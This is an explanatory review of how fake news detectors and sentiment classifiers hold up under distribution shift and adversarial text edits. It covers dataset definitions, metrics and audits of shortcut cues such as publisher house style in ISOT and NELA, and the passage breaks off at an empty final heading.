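# How fake news detectors and sentiment classifiers hold up under distribution shift and adversarial changes to text

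## The two classification tasks and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels an opinion, usually a film or product review, as positive or negative, and businesses use such programs to summarise what customers write. A fake news detector labels a news article or political statement as real or fake, and is meant to reduce the slow manual work of fact-checkers. Researchers usually train both on labelled examples, and both tend to score well on further examples from the same collection. Robustness is how much of that score a classifier keeps when the texts come from somewhere else, or when someone edits them to cause a wrong label.

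### Opinions

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, defined sentiment classification as sorting documents by overall opinion instead of by topic. They collected film reviews from an internet newsgroup, kept those with a star rating or numerical score, and converted these ratings into labels automatically, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand. They left neutral reviews out of their experiments, and many later datasets also drop the middle of the scale.

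Sentiment is harder to classify than it looks. Two graduate students each listed positive and negative words, such as "dazzling" and "hideous". Counting the words on each list classified 58% and 64% of a balanced set of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best trained classifier reached 82.9%. Pang and colleagues pointed out that "How could anyone sit through this movie?" contains no obviously negative word. Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, scored reviews by how strongly their phrases were associated with "excellent" or "poor", and classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews.

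Sentiment is fairly tractable because the person who wrote the review also chose the rating, though the two don't always match. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) quote a critic who admits that his grade sometimes differs from what his review implies. When Pang and Lee compared reviews half a star apart, they judged the order correctly 69% of the time, but they made no mistakes once the gap reached a star and a half. When reviews are plainly good or plainly bad, a reader can usually tell which is which from the text.

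### News

That is much less true of news, where researchers don't even agree on what "fake" means. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (Murayama, 2021) surveys 118 datasets and finds both a broad definition (false news) and a narrow one (news that is false on purpose). Most papers favour the narrow definition but take their labels from fact-checking sites, most of which do not judge intent.

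It also matters what the label attaches to. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish labels on claims, on articles and on publishers:

- **Claim.** An expert checks one statement. LIAR, the dataset that Wang (2017) introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, holds 12,836 short statements which editors at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on six steps from "pants on fire" to "true". Researchers often fold the six into two; *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts the lower three as fake, which makes 44% of the statements fake.
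- **Article.** An expert judges a whole document, which may mix true claims with false ones.
- **Publisher.** Every article inherits the reputation of its outlet. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, built the corpus now known as LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) this way, with The Onion as satire and Natural News as propaganda. Such labels are cheap and therefore plentiful, but noisy, since an unreliable site also prints true stories.

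Some datasets blend these levels. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) has two parts. In the first, PolitiFact's verdict on a claim becomes the label of the article that carried it. The second takes its fake stories from GossipCop, a site that scored celebrity gossip from 0 to 10. Almost 90% of the stories there scored below 5, so the researchers took all their real stories from another outlet, E! Online. A classifier could therefore do well on the second part just by recognising E! Online's house style.

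At any level, a classifier that sees only the text cannot check facts. In one LIAR statement, Donald Trump claims that growth in American gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact rejected the claim using official statistics, which showed growth below zero 42 times in 68 years, but a classifier could not get those statistics from the statement's wording. Murayama separates fake news detection, where the program gets no explicit evidence, from fact verification, where it does. A detector has to rely on features that tend to accompany falsehood, such as tone, topic or a publisher's habits. A large language model may also remember relevant facts from its training, though not facts about events after its training. LIAR statements average 18 words, which leaves little room for style, and Wang's best text-only model chose the right one of six labels 27.0% of the time, against 20.8%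 for always giving the most common label. That model dates from 2017, but a newer one given only the text would lack the same evidence.

### Fine-tuned encoders and zero-shot models

Many robustness experiments test fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text and converts a document into a list of numbers. To fine-tune it, developers add a small layer that converts those numbers into a score for each label, then train the whole network on labelled examples of the task. A zero-shot large language model (LLM) is given a prompt instead, with no training on labelled examples of the task. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) began the prompt with the article, asked whether it was real or fake news, offered the answers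 A and B, and took the model's next token as its answer. They varied which letter stood for "fake" because models tend to favour A.

Without training on the task, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 74% to 77% on PolitiFact articles, 77% to 89% on LUN, and 58% to 62% on GossipCop. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) had reported 88%, 83% and 74% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same benchmarks. Training on the task clearly helped on GossipCop and probably on PolitiFact, where the test set has only 90 articles and a score of 74% could reflect a true rate from 65% to 82%. On LUN, two of the three open models did better than RoBERTa. These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures don't show how well the strongest current systems would do.

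### Distribution shift

A classifier's training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), where x is a text and y is its correct label. The data it is later used on follow a distribution Q(x, y), and distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Researchers usually test a classifier on a held-out part of the same collection, which makes Q equal to P by construction and so hides the effect of any shift. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states formally that the error rate on a benchmark estimates the error rate in use only if P and Q are approximately the same.

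A joint distribution factors as P(x)·P(y | x) or as P(y)·P(x | y), which gives separate places for a change to enter.

Under **covariate shift**, the texts change, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but any given text would still deserve the same label. For example, a detector trained on election stories may be applied to stories about a pandemic, or a classifier trained on book reviews to reviews of kettles. Verhoeven and colleagues regard such shifts as practically guaranteed for news, because its value lies in its novelty.

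**The class proportions change.** Q(y) differs from P(y), but the texts within each class look the same as before. The GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet is 24% fake as originally collected and 50% fake in the subset that Wu and colleagues drew from it. Pang and colleagues gathered 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews, then kept 700 of each. Such a change can greatly affect what share of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fake articles and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 500 of 1,000 articles are fake, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 50 are fake, the same detector raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

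**The correct label for the same text can change** when Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). "The prime minister has resigned" may be false on Monday and true on Tuesday. "The battery lasts four hours" was praise for a laptop in 2005 and would be a complaint now.

Real cases mix these types of shift, and which type applies depends partly on what the classifier uses. Verma splits an article into the content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", meaning the style and formatting of its publisher. If a benchmark takes its real and fake articles from separate publishers, the signature predicts the label almost perfectly there and much less well elsewhere. Someone who checks the content only has new texts to judge, but a classifier that relies on the signature is worse off because the relation between signature and label has changed, so its old rule is now wrong rather than just untested.

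### Adversarial examples

With an adversarial example, somebody picks the new text because it makes the classifier fail. Let f be a classifier that labels x correctly. A text x′ is an adversarial example if

- x′ is similar to x, that is, sim(x, x′) ≥ ε for some chosen threshold ε;
- the true label of x′ is still y;
- f(x′) ≠ y.

The formula in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the altered text be similar to the original and that the classifier's prediction change. Human judges check whether the true label is unchanged and whether the text still sounds natural. The label check needs people because a program that could reliably identify the true label would already solve the classification task.

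The similarity condition is easier to state for images than for text. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can change each one by too little for the eye to notice, and the condition is a limit on the largest change. Even the smallest edit to text changes a whole character or word. A reader can see it, and it may reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not dull". In news, changing a date can make a true report false while leaving the sentence nearly identical. Jin and colleagues use a second neural network to convert the original and altered texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and require the vectors to point in nearly the same direction. This is a proxy for similarity of meaning, and whether it matches people's judgments is an empirical question.

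Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim, the classifier under attack. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's internal parameters and can calculate which words matter most to the prediction. With score-based black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts, but gets back a confidence score as well as the label, and can tell how much a word matters by deleting it and seeing how far the score drops. Jin and colleagues assume this kind of access, and their attack on BERT used an average of 1,134 queries per film review, which a live service might well notice or refuse. Label-only access gives the attacker even less information, because most small edits don't change the label. Some attacks need no access at all. For example, Wu and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN without consulting the detector first.

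### Scores

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the correct label. It makes a classifier look better than it is when one label is rare. If 90 of 100 articles are real, a program that always answers "real" scores 90%. F1 is calculated for one label at a time. For the label "fake", precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. The program that always answers "real" gets an F1 of 0.95 for real articles and 0 for fake ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

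Comparing accuracy with macro-F1 is useful even on balanced data. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 61.5% on GossipCop but a macro-F1 of only 56.3%, a sign that it favoured one answer. RoBERTa's two scores were practically equal.

A weakness of F1 for a single label is that it changes with the class proportions. In the example of the 1,000 articles, F1 for "fake" falls from 0.90 to 0.47 as fakes become rare, while accuracy stays at 90%. Verma saw this effect when a classifier's F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.81 on unfamiliar topics. Resampling the test articles to the original proportions brought F1 back to 0.94, so about three quarters of the drop had little to do with the classifier's ability to tell real articles from fake ones.

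The usual measures of robustness to attack are after-attack accuracy and attack success rate. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 27 of those, after-attack accuracy is 63%. The attack success rate is 30% (27 of 90) because it counts only the texts the classifier originally got right. A weaker classifier that starts with 70 correct and loses 21 has the same attack success rate but an after-attack accuracy of 49%, so neither figure means much without the original accuracy. Both figures also describe only the attack tested, and a better attack may lower accuracy further. Only certified accuracy, which rests on a proof, rules that out for a stated set of changes.

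Wu and colleagues report a decline in F1 of "up to 38%", but this figure is in percentage points. The score fell from 71.0 to 32.6, a loss of more than half its starting value.

### The recurring datasets

Studies often reuse the same few datasets. The labels in ISOT, which is also on the data-sharing site Kaggle as "Fake and Real News", are based on the publisher. The real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. In a sample of 20,000 articles, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that real ones averaged 395 words and fake ones 429. Jin and colleagues used a different fake news dataset from Kaggle, whose articles averaged 885 words, so results on "the Kaggle dataset" are not always comparable.

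The MR collection consists of short extracts from film reviews, which Pang and Lee downloaded from Rotten Tomatoes. Each extract has the label of its full review, even if the extract would read as neutral on its own. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) uses the same extracts with new labels from crowd workers, so agreement between results on MR and SST is weaker confirmation than it seems.

| Dataset | Text and average length | Source of the label | Size |
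|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT/Kaggle | News articles, about 400 words | Publisher | 21,417 real, 23,481 fake |
| PolitiFact (FakeNewsNet) | Political news articles | Fact-checkers' verdict on a claim | 624 real, 432 fake; balanced subset of 450 |
| GossipCop (FakeNewsNet) | Celebrity news articles | Fake: GossipCop score below 5; real: publisher | 16,817 real, 5,323 fake; balanced subset of 7,916 |
| LUN | News articles, 204 to 1,169 tokens depending on the outlet | Publisher | About 74,500; balanced subset of 7,500 |
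| LIAR | Single statements, 18 tokens | PolitiFact editors, six grades | 12,836 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, 215 words | Reviewer's rating | 50,000 |
| MR | Film review extracts, 20 words | Verdict of the full review | 10,662 |
| Yelp | Business reviews, 152 words | Reviewer's stars | 598,000 |
| Amazon reviews | Product reviews, length varies by collection | Reviewer's stars | Several collections, from thousands to millions |
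| SST | Single sentences from film reviews, about 19 words | Crowd workers | 11,855 |

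## Audits of fake news datasets: what the classifiers learn

To audit a dataset, researchers test one simple classifier on altered versions of the data, instead of comparing classifiers on a fixed dataset as they usually do. They either remove one cue at a time and measure how much the score drops, or hide everything except the cue. If the classifier still does well with only the cue, it is possible to do well on that benchmark without reading the articles.

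Researchers audit fake news datasets to find shortcuts, surface features that predict the label in one dataset but have no stable link to truth. Many of these shortcuts reflect a text's provenance, meaning who published or produced it.

### Leaks in the ISOT corpus

Verma audited the ISOT dataset, where published accuracies often exceed 99%. The main test classifier was logistic regression on weighted word counts. It learns one weight for each word or two-word phrase and adds up the weights of those in an article, so anyone can see which words pushed the result towards "fake". When Verma shuffled the labels, the score fell to chance, which suggests that the code wasn't exposing the correct labels to the classifier.

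The worst leak is the subject field, a tag attached to each article. Real articles have the tag "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other tags, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier given only the tag reaches an F1 of 1.000. The name Reuters also appears in 99.2% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus contains 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake. After a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

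These leaks explain very little of the near-perfect scores. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.9935 on titles and article text without the subject field. When Verma also deleted the agency's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only to 0.9814.

The remaining signal is house style. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports. Those that counted most towards "fake" included "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from the way websites embed clips and credit photographs. When Verma deleted the 100 strongest words, F1 was still 0.960, and with the strongest 1,000 deleted it was 0.926. A publisher's habits affect so many words that deleting a short list of them does not remove the signal. The signal is also easy to learn, since 543 labelled articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

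A source's style shows even in its headlines. In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, Iceland (2023) trained six pretrained language models on ISOT titles alone, and they classified 98.5% to 99.9% of test titles correctly. That style has little to do with whether a story is true, since a false story from Reuters would still read like its other stories.

### New topics and a fixed threshold

If a classifier has learned house style, it should do worse when the style changes. Verma trained the best of four linear classifiers on American political news from Reuters and fake articles with three of the six tags, then tested it on Reuters world news and fake articles with the other three. Its F1 was 0.8067 on the new topics, compared with 0.9905 on an ordinary random split. This is the drop mentioned earlier as an example of how class proportions affect F1.

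The classifier still caught 95% of the fake articles, down from 99%. But its precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701, so three in ten of the articles it flagged as fake were real.

Fake articles made up 11.9% of this test instead of 46.1%. Verma's figures imply about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The classifier flagged about 1,250 of the fake articles and about 530 of the real ones (5.5%). The original class proportions would have meant only about 1,530 real articles and about 84 false alarms, which is why resampling brought F1 back to 0.9427.

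F1 fell sharply because the false alarm rate rose more than ninefold and real articles came to outnumber fakes by seven to one. On the random split, the classifier had wrongly flagged only 0.6% of real articles. At that rate, F1 would have been about 0.95 even with so few fakes. F1 was also high, at 0.977, when Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, though only 11.3% of the test articles were fake. House style changed little over the period, so splitting by date didn't expose the shortcut.

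A fixed cut-off can make the collapse look worse. A classifier scores each article and calls it fake if the score is above the cut-off. On unfamiliar topics, the scores of real articles may rise above the cut-off, though most remain lower than those of fake articles. The classifier can then rank the articles well but label many of them wrongly. The best possible cut-off would have raised F1 from 0.807 to 0.889, but finding it takes labelled articles on the new topics, which the operators of a new detector wouldn't have.

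Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks articles from most to least suspicious, without using a cut-off. At each fake article in the ranking, precision is the share of articles up to and including that one that are fake. Average precision is the mean of those shares, and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the order is fake, real, fake, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83.

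By this measure the linear classifier lost 5.2 points on new topics. Average precision depends partly on class proportions. If the example had two real articles in the middle instead of one, its average precision would be 0.75. Verma assumes that class proportions have no effect, and so treats the whole drop as a loss of ability. Most of it probably is, because average precision stayed at 0.996 on the later articles, where fakes were about as rare as in the new topics.

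| Test articles | Share fake | Classifier | F1 | F1 at original proportions | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | Linear | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 |
| | | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | 11.9% | Linear | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 |
| | | DistilBERT | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | Linear | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 |
| | | DistilBERT | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 |

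DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, beat the linear classifier on the random split but did far worse on new topics. It lost 12.9 points of average precision, and at its usual cut-off it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Verma trained it with five different random seeds, and each time it ranked articles on new topics worse than the linear classifier. A developer would have had no warning, because its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995.

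Verma's explanation is that no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A rule based on truth and a rule based on house style would fit the training data equally well, and training tends to find whichever is easier to learn. A more powerful model learns the easy rule more exactly. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model, trained with standard settings. The tags separate sections and sources as well as subjects, so the loss isn't due to topic alone.

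### From ISOT to LIAR

For the harshest test, Verma trained two linear classifiers and DistilBERT on all of ISOT and tested them on the PolitiFact statements in LIAR. Their ROC-AUC scores were between 0.54 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers were also less accurate than a program that always answers "real".

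This shows that little of what they learned from ISOT helps with LIAR, but the two datasets differ in genre as well as publisher, since LIAR consists of short statements instead of whole articles. LIAR is also difficult even for classifiers trained on it, so one trained on another dataset was unlikely to do very well. Iceland trained 12 models on LIAR, leaving out the two middle grades of truthfulness, and the best reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with about 56% for always answering "real".

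Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't just genre. *Transforming Fake News* (2021) cites an earlier neural network trained on ISOT that generalised poorly to another collection of news articles. Iceland compared five datasets using only titles or short statements, which removes most of the difference in length. The two transformer models that generalised best still had mostly F1 scores close to 50% on datasets they weren't trained on.

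Verma, an independent researcher working alone, studied one corpus in depth. The code is public, so others can rerun the tests, and a larger team has confirmed part of the result. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, examined 45 datasets. Where they had the text, they trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as "the". They flagged 12 datasets, including ISOT, because those words predicted the labels unrealistically well. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labelled false.

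They also tested whether dates alone could predict the labels, and ISOT failed that check too. In two Twitter datasets, the part of the tweet ID that records posting time was enough to reach an F1 above 80%. These findings are compatible with Verma's good results on later articles. Dates can predict labels because the collectors gathered real and fake items from different periods, even if each publisher's style stays the same.

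### Recognising the publisher

ISOT is an extreme case because all its real news comes from one source. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) studied NELA, a large collection of articles from many news sites. Each article takes its publisher's label, so an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen is labelled unreliable.

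They first split the articles at random, so that most sites appeared in both training and test data. Then they split by site, so that no site appeared in both. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for every model:

| Model and input | Random split | Split by site |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

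The last figure is an average over five ways of dividing the sites, and individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. RoBERTa did best on sites that resembled a training site with the same label, so a new site with an unfamiliar style would be harder to classify than the average suggests. Verhoeven and colleagues later built a corpus, misinfo-general, for testing classifiers on new publishers, topics and periods.

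Zhou and colleagues then tested for memorisation by giving each site a random label, so that a model could score well only by recognising the site and remembering its label. RoBERTa still reached 95.0% on the random split, compared with 96.9% with the true ratings. This shows that RoBERTa can memorise sites, but not that it does so when trained on the true ratings. Its drop to 80.4% on unseen sites is evidence that it does, at least in part. But 80.4% is well above the 50% that guessing would give, so RoBERTa had also learned something that unreliable sites have in common, which could be a tabloid tone as easily as a sign of falsehood.

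The same team proposed an easy check for new datasets, which is to train a simple word-count model and compare it with the best model available. If the gap is small and the most important words make no sense as evidence, the dataset probably has a shortcut. On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the simple model scored 86.9% and a published BERT model 86.4%. On FakeNewsNet, the simple model scored about 78% from titles alone, while a BERT model that also had the articles scored 81%. The words that pointed most strongly to unreliable news in FakeNewsNet were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". The model learned celebrities' names because fact-checkers of celebrity gossip pick stories about celebrities.

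### Reversing a cue

Researchers can delete a cue to test whether a classifier needs it, or reverse the cue to test whether the classifier will follow it to the wrong answer. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reversed cues on 16 datasets. They selected training data in which most fake items were negative in tone and most real ones positive, then tested on data with the opposite pairing. They did the same with writing style, topic and perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. As a control, they trained the same classifier on a random sample of equal size.

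On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, a classifier built on the encoder DeBERTa scored 89.7% in the control and 31.0% when the link with tone was reversed. With two classes, a score far below 50% is hard to explain unless the classifier relied on tone or something closely tied to it. On some datasets, however, accuracy barely changed, and on a few it rose. Some test sets also seem to have been very small, since the two Pheme scores match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29.

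Wan and colleagues deliberately built these links into the training data. In the original Pheme data, fake and real items are similar on all four features. The experiment therefore shows how readily a classifier learns a shortcut when one is available, but it is weaker evidence of how many shortcuts existing datasets contain.

### Separating authorship from truth

In all these datasets, whether a text is true is correlated with who wrote it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, separated the two by having a language model write both the true and the false texts. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, long used to identify authors. For each task, they further trained a classifier from Grover, a language model for news that includes a detector of machine-written articles.

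In one experiment, Grover continued CNN articles by answering a question about each story. People labelled each answer as true or false, and the classifier had to predict the label. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from answer length, because an answer with any false statement counted as false and longer answers had more chances to include one. On false answers of at most ten words, accuracy fell to 62%.

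The classifier distinguished Grover's answers from human ones with 83% accuracy and detected a single machine-written sentence at the end of a New York Times article with 95% accuracy. It was much less accurate at telling true text from false.

In another experiment, Schuster and colleagues altered New York Times articles by adding and removing "not" or "no". The classifier scored 53% with two changes per article, little better than guessing, and 65% with ten. Inserting a single word can reverse a claim and leave the style almost unchanged. Style rewriting, as in the CNN-style articles of Wu and colleagues, instead changes the style and is meant to keep the claims.

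One volunteer did the question-answering task without looking anything up and got an F1 of 0.68, close to the classifier's 0.71. Another, who could consult outside sources, got 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, this only tentatively suggests that doing better required outside evidence rather than more sensitivity to style. The language models date from 2019. Newer ones write more fluently, but that seems unlikely to make their false sentences easier to distinguish from their true ones by style.

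### Whether wording can reveal falsehood

These audits leave open the possibility that text alone sometimes carries a signal of falsehood. An audit can show that a particular classifier relied on something else because the dataset allowed it to, but it can't rule out every feature that another classifier might learn from better data. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who lie write differently from people who don't. Their own results concern language models, which wrote true and false sentences in much the same style.

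LIAR offers weak evidence that classifiers can learn signs of falsehood from text. Its statements come from many speakers, so a classifier can't simply recognise a publisher, yet Iceland's best model was about 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The model might have learned signs of falsehood, or just which subjects and phrases tend to get false ratings from PolitiFact.

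Any such signal is limited because many short claims don't contain enough information to judge. Nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts examine claims from 29 datasets, and all eight judged that at least half were impossible to assess without searching for further evidence. For LIAR and most of the other datasets, more than a quarter of the claims remained impossible to assess even with a web search. Whole articles were easier to assess because they supply more context.

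The labels can also make a good system score poorly. Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a web search tool and tested it on LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims. Two experts examined 100 answers that disagreed with the label and found the reasoning valid in 55 of them. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the statement was true and didn't mention the video.

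A fairer test of whether classifiers detect falsehood would need true and false articles from the same publisher on the same subjects. Verma suggests collecting articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected. House style would then be the same in the true and false articles, so a classifier could not use it to tell them apart.

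## Fake news detectors tested on new periods, topics and publishers

A detector that has learned the house styles of particular outlets is accurate only on articles from those outlets. Researchers measure how much accuracy a detector loses on other articles by excluding entire publishers, years, events or topics from training and testing on them. They compare the result with the detector's score on unseen articles from the same pool as the training data.

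The effects of a new period, topic and publisher are hard to test separately. Articles from a later year cover new events, and a dataset of them often includes new publishers too, so a detector's lower score might come from either. A researcher would isolate the effect of time by training the detector on articles from 2019 and testing it on articles from 2020 by the same outlets.

### How misinfo-general is built

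Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general dataset to vary these factors separately. They began with the NELA collections, which contain 7.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022. The original publisher labels were inconsistent and often wrong, so they took new ones from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers rate news outlets. An article counts as unreliable if the site lists its outlet as a questionable source (extreme bias or propaganda), a conspiracy or pseudoscience site, or satire. All other articles count as reliable.

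They then removed as many shortcuts as they could. They dropped sites that mainly republish other outlets' work, deleted duplicates, and threw out any article that shared more than 5% of its sentences with others from the same publisher. They also replaced web addresses, Twitter handles and outlets' mentions of their own names with neutral placeholders. This left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers.

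To check the masking, they trained the same kind of model to identify the publisher instead of classifying its reliability. Its F1, averaged over publishers, was only 0.04. This suggests the masking worked but doesn't prove it, because picking one outlet out of hundreds is much harder than choosing between two labels. A detector can also benefit from using an article's similarity to those of unreliable outlets in general, without identifying which outlet wrote it.

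The detector was DeBERTa-v3, an encoder from the same family as BERT. Verhoeven and colleagues froze most of it, trained mainly the small layers that produce the label, and gave it the first 512 tokens of each article. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than F1 to the class proportions. If TP and TN are the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles labelled correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

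MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1.

| Held out for testing | MCC on familiar data | MCC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| One event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
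| Left-wing publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-wing publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

### Which changes hurt most

Even on the random split, before any shift, the detector's F1 for unreliable articles was only 0.57, mostly because it missed many of them. Detectors trained and tested on ISOT reach 0.99. Freezing the encoder probably lowered the score somewhat, but the gap also suggests that much of the usual near-perfect accuracy depends on datasets that draw on few publishers and leave traces of them in the text.

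Detection was no worse on articles about the pandemic. Verhoeven and colleagues pooled all six years of articles, held out those from 2020 to 2022 that contained a word such as "lockdown" or "mask", and trained on the rest. The subject was new to DeBERTa, because the news in its pretraining data ended in February 2019. But the training set included the same publishers, and they apparently wrote about COVID-19 much as they had written about everything else.

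Performance fell by about 0.10 on new publishers, less than the researchers had expected. They suspected that the variety of the training data had helped, and tested this by keeping only the most prolific publisher in each rating category. The training sets still held hundreds of thousands of articles, but the average drop on new publishers rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Detectors in ISOT experiments have similarly narrow training data, with only one source of real news.

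The largest losses came from new kinds of publisher. When right-wing outlets were held out of training, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.60 for reliable articles and from 0.58 to 0.26 for unreliable ones, as the detector misclassified more articles of both kinds. Holding out questionable sources also caused a large drop, but holding out conspiracy sites had little effect. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable ones, whereas conspiracy sites tend to cover subjects of their own.

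Pooled scores also obscure results for small outlets, because the most prolific tenth of publishers wrote 40% to 60% of each year's articles. A statistical model of accuracy by publisher estimated typical accuracy at 93% for reliable outlets in the political centre, 79% for reliable outlets on the right and 31% for questionable sources on the right. Each tenfold increase in an outlet's training articles nearly doubled the odds of a correct label. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, had already found signs of bias against small and conservative-leaning credible sites in several other classifiers, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model.

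### Does age alone make a detector worse?

Verhoeven and colleagues describe the variation across years as smaller than expected, although the average loss over time, 0.13, is larger than the loss on new publishers. Their year-by-year scores look better than that average, because detectors trained on any single year from 2018 to 2022 scored 0.40 on average in the other years. Even if the 2017 detector had only guessed, the simple average over all six would be 0.33, so the reported average is presumably based on a different weighting or selection of articles.

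A detector trained on the 2020 edition scored 0.47 on articles from both 2019 and 2020, while one trained on the 2019 edition fell from 0.44 on articles from 2019 to 0.40 on articles from 2020. The gap is one year in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the 2020 edition's wider range of publishers or its larger size. The published counts and overlaps imply that nearly all of the 234 publishers in the 2019 edition also appear in the 2020 edition, but that only about half of the 438 publishers in the 2020 edition appear in the 2019 edition.

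The 2017 edition fits this account less well. About 77 of its 92 publishers are also in the 2020 edition, but the 2020 detector scored only 0.34 on it. Verhoeven and colleagues speculate that the editions differ in ways unrelated to the publishers' style, and the collectors did change their methods over the years. But three years of change in the news itself could also have contributed to the low score.

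Other researchers have reported both slow and steep declines in performance over time. *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) tested classifiers that relied on hand-crafted measures of content, such as writing style. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance degrades quickly, but Horne and colleagues called the decline slow, and slower than they had expected. They could offset it with online learning, in which the classifier keeps updating on newly labelled articles.

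In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) report a much steeper drop. They trained BERT on the 2019 edition of NELA, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.787 on other articles from that edition to 0.613 on the 2020 edition. Verhoeven and colleagues found a loss of 0.04 over a period that included both years. The two metrics aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

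Kishi and colleagues used the original NELA labels, kept only the sources labelled reliable or unreliable, and did not match the publishers across editions. The full 2019 edition covers 261 sources and the full 2020 edition covers 519. Among the articles they kept, the share that were fake rose from 22% to 52%, but this change explains little of the drop. A detector that caught 65% of fake articles and wrongly flagged 8% of real ones in both years would have a macro-F1 of 0.79 at the 2019 proportions and 0.78 at the 2020 ones. The other possible causes are the new sources, inconsistent labels and the passage of time. Time is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drop was much smaller after relabelling and matching the publishers.

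Date and label can also be correlated within a single dataset, as in the Twitter collections where tweet IDs predicted the labels. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) matched the best published results on the Twitter16 benchmark using only the first three digits of the ID. A detector that relies on this cue loses it when tested on another period, even if neither the language nor the news has changed.

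### From one dataset to another

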